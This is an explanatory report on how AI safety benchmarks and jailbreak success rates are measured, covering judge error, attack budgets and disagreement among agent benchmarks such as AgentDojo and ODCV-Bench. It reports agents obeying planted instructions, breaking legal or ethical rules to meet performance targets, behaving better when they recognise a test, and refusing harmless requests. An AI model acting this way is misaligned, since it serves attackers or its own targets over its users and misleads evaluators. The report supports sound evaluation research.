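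Allowing two attacks the same number of responses doesn't make the comparison equal in every other respect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model. The first succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, and the second on 32% with one response each. When the researchers allowed both at most five responses, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. But cutting the first attack's budget also meant that it searched from one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses can't account for the whole reversal.

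Tries can also differ in their settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack in nine configurations on 100 prompts. Against Mistral-7B, the average configuration succeeded on 40% of prompts, the best configuration succeeded on 69%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88%. A paper could report any of these as "the attack success rate". A rule can also require more consistency. *The Great Pretender* (2026) scores an attack by whether it keeps working when repeated. The rate then falls with more repeats, because prompts that succeeded once by luck drop out.

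Some developers now report two failure rates side by side. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful response and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For cyber misuse, influence operations and several other areas, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search eventually produced a harmful response in most scenarios. The first rate alone would make the model look much harder to break than the second would.

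The right number of tries, K, depends on the purpose of the comparison. A service that suspends accounts after a few refused requests can reasonably focus on small values of K, but K has no practical limit for an open-weight model that an attacker runs at home. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at a range of K values. For A and B, this would show the success-rate lines crossing between three and four tries.

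### What a judge's errors do to a rate

Even when two estimands match exactly, the judge can make mistakes. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. If the true failure rate is α, the judge flags a fraction TPR of the α that are real failures and a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The rate it reports will on average be

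expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Suppose both have a true failure rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge might have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, which gives an expected measured failure rate of 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, it might have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, and checking its overall accuracy on each system would not reveal this.

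When failures are rare, false positives matter far more than misses because the judge has many more acceptable responses to misjudge. A judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 6% of acceptable responses would report failure rates of about 7.7% for A and 11.0% for B if their true rates were 2% and 6%. A would still have the lower rate, but B's rate would appear to be less than one and a half times A's when it is really three times A's. About three quarters of A's reported failures would be false positives.

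Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's errors. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response, and a request counts as broken when any of 50 responses is flagged, then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, of requests will count as broken even if the model never fails. A judge that looks excellent on single responses may therefore be useless when each request is scored on 50. Nguyen and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that testers should check a judge under the same counting rule they use for the final result.

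### How far judges disagree

The choice of judge can greatly change a measured failure rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B, a general model, followed written instructions to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer was.

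For one class of attack, keyword matching found successes in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier in 94 (62.7%) and the model judge in 4 (2.7%). That attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the model judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to it, and 31 only restated the request in English, without refusing or helping. For another attack, the model judge was less strict than the classifier, finding 56 successes in 150 cases where the classifier found none.

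When judging methods disagree, human labels are needed to determine which is right. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judging methods with human labels on datasets of 400 and 330 request-response pairs. Five of the methods need a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences in their results would come from the methods.

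JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each, was the most accurate judge. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second dataset, but only 73 of the 330 responses in that dataset were real successes, and about 35% of the responses it flagged as successes were not.

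JADES also introduced the first dataset, which may favour its definition of success. The second came from a competing team, and JADES led there too, so its lead is probably real. Three people labelled each response in the first dataset, and their agreement was good but not perfect (0.82, where 1 is complete agreement), so some of the judges' "errors" are cases on which people also disagree.

The same judge can give quite different results under different instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response under 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm, but they varied in whether they asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they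 gave it the role of an experienced expert or used neutral language. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording without changing the structure or role shifted it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by about four points for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harms. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a developer worried about weapons could drop those requests and get a much steadier measure.

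The models' ranking changed less than their failure rates did. Zhang measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.89 over all pairs of prompts. Six models form 15 pairs, so two prompts typically disagreed about slightly less than one pair. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 came first or tied for first. The models in the middle switched places, particularly GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the lower failure rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, with one tie.

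Zhang describes the order of those two models as not robust, because it flipped between at least two prompts in 83.6% of resamplings of the benchmark items. That test is demanding, since an order fails it if just one of the 12 prompts reverses it. GLM-5's two leads were only 1.8 and 0.2 points, whereas Sonnet's largest was 7.2. A bigger reason for doubt is that Sonnet was judging its own responses. Zhang also had no human labels to establish which of the 12 prompts is the most accurate. The study's appendix lists GLM-5's swing as 6.4 points, but its main results list it as 18.6.

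Other experiments show similar instability. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of judge models agreed on 63% to 88% of items. Adding irrelevant details to the written policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that how much judges disagree also depends on which aspect of safety they assess.

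### Whether a shared judge and prompt set are enough

A common reply to all this is that absolute rates may be unreliable, but a comparison is still fair if both models face the same prompts and the same judge, because any errors will affect both equally. The equation for judge error shows when this is correct. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both models, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

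(TPR − FPR) × (α_B − α_A)

An inaccurate judge can still rank two models correctly, as long as it flags real failures more often than acceptable responses. Its errors shrink the measured difference between the models' failure rates but can't change the sign of that difference.

Several results support the reply. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the average failure rate of Llama 2 was 45% by keyword matching and 10% by the model judge, yet all three methods put Llama 2 first, Qwen3-8B second and Vicuna last. The large gaps in Zhang's ranking remained under every prompt. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested the idea with 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped labels at rates based on observed disagreements between judges. The ranking of models stayed close to the original, with average Spearman correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. But random flips affect every model in much the same way,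 and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out systematic bias.

Using the same judge for both models does not make their failure rates comparable if the judge makes different errors on each model. This can happen because models fail and refuse in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The two judges ranked the models' safety in opposite orders, and at most one order can be right if both judges were meant to apply the same criterion.

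The judge's error rates don't have to differ much between two models to reverse their order. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures by both A and B, but wrongly flags 6% of A's acceptable responses and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length and repeats parts of the request. For a single try, the expected measured failure rates are then 7.7% for A and 7.3% for B, which is the wrong order.

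A judge that treats two models identically can also reverse their ranking if it detects mild and severe failures at different rates. Suppose that per 1,000 requests, model A has 20 failures (10 severe and 10 mild) and model B has 60 (2 severe and 58 mild). A judge that catches every severe failure and one in ten mild ones will report about 11 failures for A and 8 for B. If the testers' criterion includes mild failures, the judge's ranking is wrong. If they care only about severe ones, the ranking is right and the original count of 20 against 60 was misleading. Without a written success criterion, there is no way to tell which case applies.

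Using several judges is some protection, but judges can share a blind spot. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated judges on responses from four models to more than 9,000 Chinese prompts. None of the judges was best at both catching unsafe responses and avoiding false alarms. With two of the 21 ways of disguising a request, all seven caught fewer of the unsafe responses. A model that was especially weak against those two would look safer than it is by a vote of all seven. (The reference labels came mostly from agreement among other models, with experts auditing samples, so they might contain shared errors too.)

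Testing both models on the same prompts has similar limits. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 "harmful" prompts from Chu and colleagues' study, to which models had complied 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the reviewers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two. Every model in the study faced the same prompts, but harmless prompts make a model that refuses harmless requests look safer. They would favor A, which refuses 12% of harmless requests, over B, which refuses 3%.

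Two versions of a model can be given the same prompts and still have scores that aren't comparable, for example if the developer trained the new version on data that includes the benchmark. A fair comparison also sometimes needs different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need separate procedures under one shared definition.

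Using the same judge and prompts for every model is a sensible starting point, and it will often be enough when the models' failure rates are far apart. When the rates are close, the testers also need to know the judge's error rates on each model. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and used Claude as the judge, so that no model was judged by one from its own developer. It also checked the judge against human labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An overall figure like this is reassuring, but it can be high even if the judge is excellent on four models and poor on the fifth.

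With separate error rates for each model, testers can rearrange the earlier equation to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction turns 0.46 into (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and 0.60 into (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. The correction works less well when failures are rare. If the judge flags 5% of a model's responses, catches 90% of real failures and has an FPR somewhere between 4% and 6%, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1.2%. It is then easier to have people read every flagged response (50 out of 1,000) and check a random sample of the rest for failures the judge missed.

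## Whether safety benchmarks rank models in the same order

Once testers have fixed the estimand, the number of tries and the judge, a benchmark can correctly rank two models on whatever it measures. Buyers and regulators usually want to call a model "safer" without naming a test, which assumes that a model that leads on one safety benchmark also leads on the others. Researchers check this assumption by running the same models on several benchmarks and comparing the rankings.

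### Measuring agreement among several rankings

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. For three or more, the usual statistic is Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. (It is not the same as Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair.) Suppose m tests each rank n models. Adding up a model's ranks gives its rank sum. If the tests agree perfectly, the safest model has a rank sum of m, the next has 2m and so on, which spreads the sums as widely as possible. If the tests have nothing in common, high and low ranks tend to cancel and the sums bunch together. W measures the spread:

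W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their mean. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank sum. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy. To correct for ties, one subtracts m × Σ(t³ − t) from the denominator, where t is the number of models in each tied group.

Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of measures, so zero is a misleading reference point. For example, model A does better than model B on three measures (compliance on a single try, planted instructions and the weakest request) and worse on severe failures. The rank sums are 5 and 7, so S is 2 and W is 24/96, or 0.25. W would also average 0.25 if a coin toss decided which model led on each of the four measures.

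If there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the m tests is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W below 1/m means the tests, on average, rank the models in somewhat opposite orders. The p-value for W is the chance that random rankings would agree at least as well as the observed ones. Researchers usually calculate it by comparing m(n − 1)W, where n is the number of models, with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This method is only approximate when there are few tests.

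### Twelve models on four agent tests

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them.

In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task that takes several steps, such as a fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether the agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. ODCV-Bench, which Li and Fung also helped to develop, has no attacker. It gives the agent a performance target that conflicts with a legal or ethical rule. Each of its 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the outcome and one that only pressures it to do so. A panel of four models rates the severity of any violation, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as misaligned.

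The researchers used 50 cases each for AgentHarm and InjecAgent, and 50 from each of AgentDojo's workspaces. These are the percentages they report, where higher is less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
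| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

The researchers could not finish running AgentHarm on Llama 4 Maverick because of rate limits, so they computed W for the other 11 models. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they concluded that the rankings are "essentially unrelated". For example, Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench and is tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

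The p-value does not show that the tests are unrelated, because a study of this size could easily miss real but modest agreement. With four tests and 11 models, W must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28.

The W of 0.10 is also surprisingly low, since four unrelated tests would give about 0.25 on average. It implies an average correlation of around -0.2 between the tests. The strongest association between any two tests was also negative, with a Kendall's rank correlation of -0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. Its p-value of 0.016 is not low enough to count as significant when there are six pairs to test. If the sign is right, models that resist planted instructions tend to be the ones that break rules to hit a target, which has no obvious explanation.

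### Scores stuck at zero

InjecAgent barely ranks these models. Ten of the 11 scored zero, and Grok 4.20's 2% is one successful attack in 50 attempts. Psychologists call this a floor effect, which occurs when nearly everyone gets the lowest possible score and the test cannot distinguish between them. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so one of these ten models could be many times more vulnerable than another even though both scored zero.

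Li and colleagues used InjecAgent's enhanced attack because the ordinary one produced almost no successes for most models. They took the first 25 cases of each of two types from the official test set, which makes the selection easy to repeat. But InjecAgent's 1,054 cases combine 17 user tools with 62 attacker tools, and if neighbouring cases resemble each other, the first 25 are less varied than a random 25 would be.

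AgentHarm has a milder version of the same problem. Apart from Grok, the models with complete data scored between 4% and 20%, and the gap between first place and sixth is three responses out of 50. An order based on so few cases can be unreliable. B's failure rate on a single try is three times A's, yet if testers send both models 50 harmful requests, A has about a 9% chance of failing more often than B and a 13% chance of tying with it. Rankings also don't reflect the size of the gaps between models. On ODCV-Bench, the one-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 counts as much towards W as the 22-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok.

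### A column that may run backwards

The AgentDojo scores need more explanation. Three of the strongest models in the study supposedly followed the attacker's instructions every time.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The workspace setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9, which makes 629 cases. After each run, a program called the security function inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a model as judge because an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

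In the original design, the security function "checks whether the attacker goal has been met", so a positive result means that the attack worked. Li and colleagues describe their attack success rate as one minus security. If their security figure was the average result of that function, the whole column would show the share of attacks that failed, and the models at 100% would be the ones that resisted every attack.

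They ran the version of *AgentDojo* for Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that version's documentation is ambiguous enough to allow this mistake. The Inspect Evals page defines security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, but then calls it the "targeted attack success rate" in brackets. A safe model scores high on the first definition and low on the second.

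Published results also make the 100% figures hard to believe. Inspect Evals lists attack success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about a year older than Claude Opus 4.6, and 31.4% for GPT-4o, which is older still. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The three models at 100% on AgentDojo were at 0% on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack.

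Even an agent that tried to carry out the attacker's goal would probably fail sometimes. AgentDojo's attacker goals take 1 to 20 steps, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to complete the goal even after the injection had misled them.

Some evidence suggests that the AgentDojo column is not reversed. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack because they were better at doing what the injected text asked. Li and colleagues explained the 100% scores in much the same way, saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. Llama 4 Maverick's results also fit the printed column better than a reversed one. It was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, at 42%, and a reversal would change its AgentDojo score from 92% to a fairly good 8%.

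The researchers' other defence is weaker. They point out that the models rank similarly in AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace settings, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. These correlations are good evidence that the ranking isn't noise, but they don't rule out a subtraction in the wrong direction, which would reverse the ranking in every setting and leave the correlations unchanged.

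It seems more likely than not that the column is reversed, but this is unconfirmed. The scorer's code or the log of a single run would settle it. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the banking tasks and the log shows that the attacker's account is empty at the end, the column is reversed.

### How much depends on that column

Reversing one column changes the study's main result. The figures below are a new calculation from the rounded scores in the table above, corrected for ties, not Li and colleagues' own.

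| Data used | W as printed | W with AgentDojo reversed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, four tests | 0.19 (p = 0.67) | 0.56 (p = 0.01) | 0.25 |
| 11 models, without InjecAgent | 0.19 (p = 0.84) | 0.61 (p = 0.05) | 0.33 |
| 10 models, without Grok 4.20 or InjecAgent | 0.22 (p = 0.75) | 0.48 (p = 0.17) | 0.33 |

The recalculation doesn't reproduce the published 0.10, even with the column as printed. Leaving out the correction for ties gives 0.15, which is closer but still doesn't match. One possible reason is that ten models tie on InjecAgent, and software that gives tied models separate ranks in an arbitrary order would change W. The difference doesn't matter much to the conclusion, because none of these values is close to significant.

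With the column reversed, W rises to 0.56 and the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Grok 4.20 would then rank last on all four tests. It also accounts for about half of S, so the result depends heavily on one model that is much less safe than the rest. Without Grok, every remaining model scores zero on InjecAgent, so that test has to be dropped too. The other three tests then give a W of 0.48, which is higher than expected by chance but not by enough to rule chance out. So if the suspicion is right, the four tests agree that Grok is the least safe model, but they provide little evidence about the order of the other ten.

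Either way, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench rank Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro in opposite orders, and W leaves out one of these two models. Planted instructions succeeded on Llama in 42% of InjecAgent cases (95% interval 29% to 56%) and on Gemini in none (0% to 7%). On ODCV-Bench, Llama broke rules in 16% of runs (10% to 26%) and Gemini in 45% (35% to 56%). The intervals don't overlap on either benchmark. A company would prefer Gemini if it was worried about hostile web pages, and Llama if it was worried about an agent breaking rules to meet its targets.

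### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Four tests of different risks can't show whether two tests of the same risk agree. The study included only one pair that tested the same risk, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and a floor effect in InjecAgent's scores spoils that comparison. A much larger study examines whether tests of the same risk agree, but it covers only single-turn tests and no agents.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover seven safety concepts, including bias and refusal. The models come from 31 families, and the open ones range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. For benchmarks with more than 1,000 items, the researchers sampled 1,000.

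The method comes from psychology, where Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that a test of a trait should agree with other tests of the same trait, even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). If an anxiety questionnaire agrees more with a depression questionnaire than with an anxiety interview, the scores probably depend mostly on the format. Both checks concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

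Developers describe the aims of their benchmarks in many different words, so somebody first has to decide which benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. One developer wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another of a "content safety dataset", and Desai and colleagues filed both under the concept "safety detection". They then computed the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each of the 1,540 pairs of benchmarks, and compared the average for pairs that share a concept with the average for pairs that don't. Models from one family tend to score alike and aren't independent evidence, so the researchers resampled whole families when they calculated the uncertainty.

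Researchers found that the rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept often agree only weakly. A model's rank on one bias test, for example, may be a poor guide to its rank on another. Among capability benchmarks, the rankings from reasoning tests matched those from other kinds of test about as well as they matched one another, so these benchmarks may not separate reasoning from knowledge.

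The weak agreement on safety is more telling because the models vary so widely. Small errors can scramble the order of models that are nearly equal, which could plausibly explain the disagreement over Li's ten better-behaved models. That explanation is less plausible for a set that runs from tiny open models to some of the largest. The same range probably strengthens the agreement among capability tests, since a very large model will beat a very small one at almost anything.

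A second analysis used the answers to individual questions. It relies on item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level on some hidden trait and b is the difficulty of the item. For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers hid 20% of the results and predicted them in two ways, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. If the separate traits predict the hidden results better, the two benchmarks are probably measuring different things. If they don't, one trait is enough to describe both.

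This check can suggest that a benchmark is flawed but can't prove it. The formula assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, and Desai and colleagues caution that some benchmarks probably don't. A good test of "harmful content" might deliberately mix weapons, fraud and harassment, and a model can be strict about one and lax about another.

They also tested whether format affects how well rankings agree. For tests of race and gender bias, they asked whether rankings agree more when two tests concern the same group of people or when they share a design. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they asked whether rankings agree more when two tests measure the same concept or when they use the same scoring format, either multiple-choice questions or free responses judged by a model. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design agreed better than benchmarks measuring the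 same concept. Campbell and Fiske's second check is meant to detect this pattern, and the most likely explanation is that some of the scores partly reflect the format.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The best example of a benchmark that may measure something else is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Only some of the questions give enough information to answer. For instance, a question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. If the text doesn't make this clear, the right answer is that one can't tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

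BBQ is usually scored by accuracy, the share of right answers. A model can lose accuracy through prejudice or by misreading the passage. Desai and colleagues tested which matters more for the ranking by comparing BBQ's correlations with reasoning benchmarks to its correlations with other bias benchmarks. They found that the correlations with reasoning benchmarks were stronger on average. They note that an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues reached a similar result with a different statistical method.

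(The calculation ignores the sign of each correlation, so a benchmark that ranked models in exactly the opposite order to the reasoning tests would also count as close to them. That is standard for checking whether two tests are distinct, but it would not catch a column that runs backwards.)

BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model. If models A and B were equally prejudiced but A read more carefully, A would score higher. Its developer could truthfully report a better result on a bias benchmark, but that result would not show that A is less biased than B.

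### Small models and undecided verdicts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) studied 26 open models of up to 4 billion parameters, the kind people run on phones and other limited hardware. It used BBQ and four sets of harmful or sensitive prompts: AirBench (5,694 prompts), SALAD-Bench (21,318), HarmBench (400) and Simple Safety Tests (100).

The rankings again depended on the benchmark. Gemma 2-2B IT did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AirBench, but Llama 3.2 Instruct led on Simple Safety Tests. Larger models did not consistently score higher either. The two smaller versions of GPT-2 did better on AirBench than the larger ones, while in the Qwen 2.5 family larger models scored higher on BBQ, as one would expect if BBQ partly tests reasoning. One model got almost nothing right on BBQ because it kept starting its answers with words like "Okay" instead of the letter the scoring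 program required.

In this study, much of the instability comes from responses the judge could not classify. On the four prompt sets, a response scores 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant, and a model's overall score is the average. Small models produce a lot of gibberish and half-answers, so many of their responses score 0.5. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous verdicts dominate, and that the order of the models changes considerably depending on how those verdicts are treated.

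For example, suppose one model gives 50% safe, 10% harmful and 40% ambiguous responses, and another gives 65% safe, 25% harmful and 10% ambiguous ones. If ambiguous responses score 0.5, both models average 0.70. If they count as safe, the first model leads by 0.90 to 0.75 because it gave fewer harmful responses. If only clear refusals count, the second leads by 0.65 to 0.50. The first of these counts measures how often a model avoids harm and the second how often it clearly refuses, but the average doesn't clearly measure either. Publishing the three shares separately, as Shaik and colleagues do, lets readers choose which count to use.

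Some of the disagreement between the benchmarks may come from how the researchers scored them. SALAD-Bench's judge gives each response a probability of being unsafe, and the researchers converted this to the three-way scale using cut-offs fitted separately for each model. Two models could therefore produce responses with the same probabilities and receive different scores. A different judge scored the other three prompt sets, so SALAD-Bench's results may differ from theirs because of the judge as well as the prompts. Because the problem starts with garbled output, the findings shouldn't fully apply to large models, which write clearly.

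### Faulty tests or several kinds of safety

Two safety benchmarks may rank models differently because at least one measures badly, or because both measure well but cover different parts of safety. Desai and colleagues say of their own results that a low correlation between two tests with the same label could mean that one is invalid, or that their developers meant different but equally reasonable things by the label.

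The second reading, that the tests measure different things, is also possible. If Model A has fewer failures in total than Model B but a larger number of severe ones, a perfect test of total failures and a perfect test of severe failures will rank the two models differently. Li and colleagues favour this reading of their agent results. Their four tests differ in where the pressure comes from (a user, a planted instruction or a performance target), what tools the agent has and how the agent is scored. Training a model to refuse a criminal's request doesn't obviously teach it to ignore instructions in an email. So even if the four rankings turned out to be unrelated, that would not show that any of the tests was flawed.

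Several kinds of evidence can separate the two readings. The simplest is whether each test agrees with itself. If testers rerun a benchmark on fresh items and the order changes, no other benchmark could be expected to match it. By a standard formula, the correlation one should expect to observe between two tests is roughly

r_observed = r_true × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each test with its own rerun. If both of those are 0.6, two tests of exactly the same quality will correlate at only about 0.6. AgentDojo does well here, since its four main settings rank models similarly. InjecAgent, with one success among 11 models, could hardly do worse.

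If both tests are reliable and still disagree, the pattern of agreement across tests can help explain why. If there are several kinds of safety, tests of the same narrow behaviour would agree strongly and tests of different behaviours would agree weakly, whatever their format. Faulty tests would agree when they share a format, or their scores would correlate with capabilities they aren't meant to measure. Desai's results contain some evidence of both faults, in BBQ's link with reasoning and the effect of shared designs. Both count against the benchmarks concerned. The weak agreement between tests with the same label is harder to interpret because the labels are broad. "Bias" covers both choosing a stereotyped answer and writing a stereotyped story, and a model might do one without the other. Researchers could test this by dividing the labels more finely. If tests of the same narrow behaviour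 still disagreed, the breadth of the concept would be a much less plausible explanation.

Testers can also run models whose ranking they already know. In a hijacking test, an agent that ignores all instructions in emails and web pages should score at the safe end, and an agent built to obey every one of them should score near the unsafe end. This check takes very little work and would immediately reveal a score that ranks models in reverse. It would also show whether the test can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones at all.

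The best evidence would come from real incidents. If companies recorded how often attackers hijacked their agents and how often the agents broke rules on their own, researchers could check whether each benchmark predicts its own kind of incident. If two benchmarks ranked models differently but each predicted its own kind of incident well, that would show that safety has separate parts and that each benchmark measures one. But Li and colleagues report that no one has validated the results of these agent benchmarks against data on real incidents.

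## What a safety score can measure other than safety

Until someone compares benchmark scores with real incidents, testers have to rule out other explanations for a good score one at a time. The scoring rule may reward a strategy that requires no judgment. The score may depend mostly on how capable the model is. Or the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

### A high score for calling everything unsafe

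R-Judge is a benchmark of 571 records of what AI agents did, 301 of them unsafe. The model under test reads each record and says whether it is safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records marked unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records in the set that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With π = 301/571, or 0.527, its F1 is 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

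F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so models that treat safe records very differently can get similar scores. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, and its F1 was 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 4% of them, but its F1 was also about 0.70 (calculated for this report from the paper's rounded figures). Someone choosing a model to monitor agents by F1 alone would rate the two as equal, even though Llama would raise an alarm about almost everything.

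Statisticians have long known that a program can earn a high F1 score by labeling every item unsafe. Its score rises with the share of unsafe items, reaching 0.947 when 90% of the set is unsafe. Testers can easily check for this problem by scoring a few programs that always give the same answer and seeing which real models they beat. The remedy is to publish the error rates on safe and unsafe items separately. If a single number is needed, balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on each kind, so any program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

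### The same 18 models on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also ran InjecAgent and AgentHarm, using each benchmark's official code. Eighteen models released in 2024 and 2025 had usable results on all three benchmarks. Four of those models show how far the rankings differ. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge (safe records passed) | InjecAgent (planted instructions resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful tasks not completed) |
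|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

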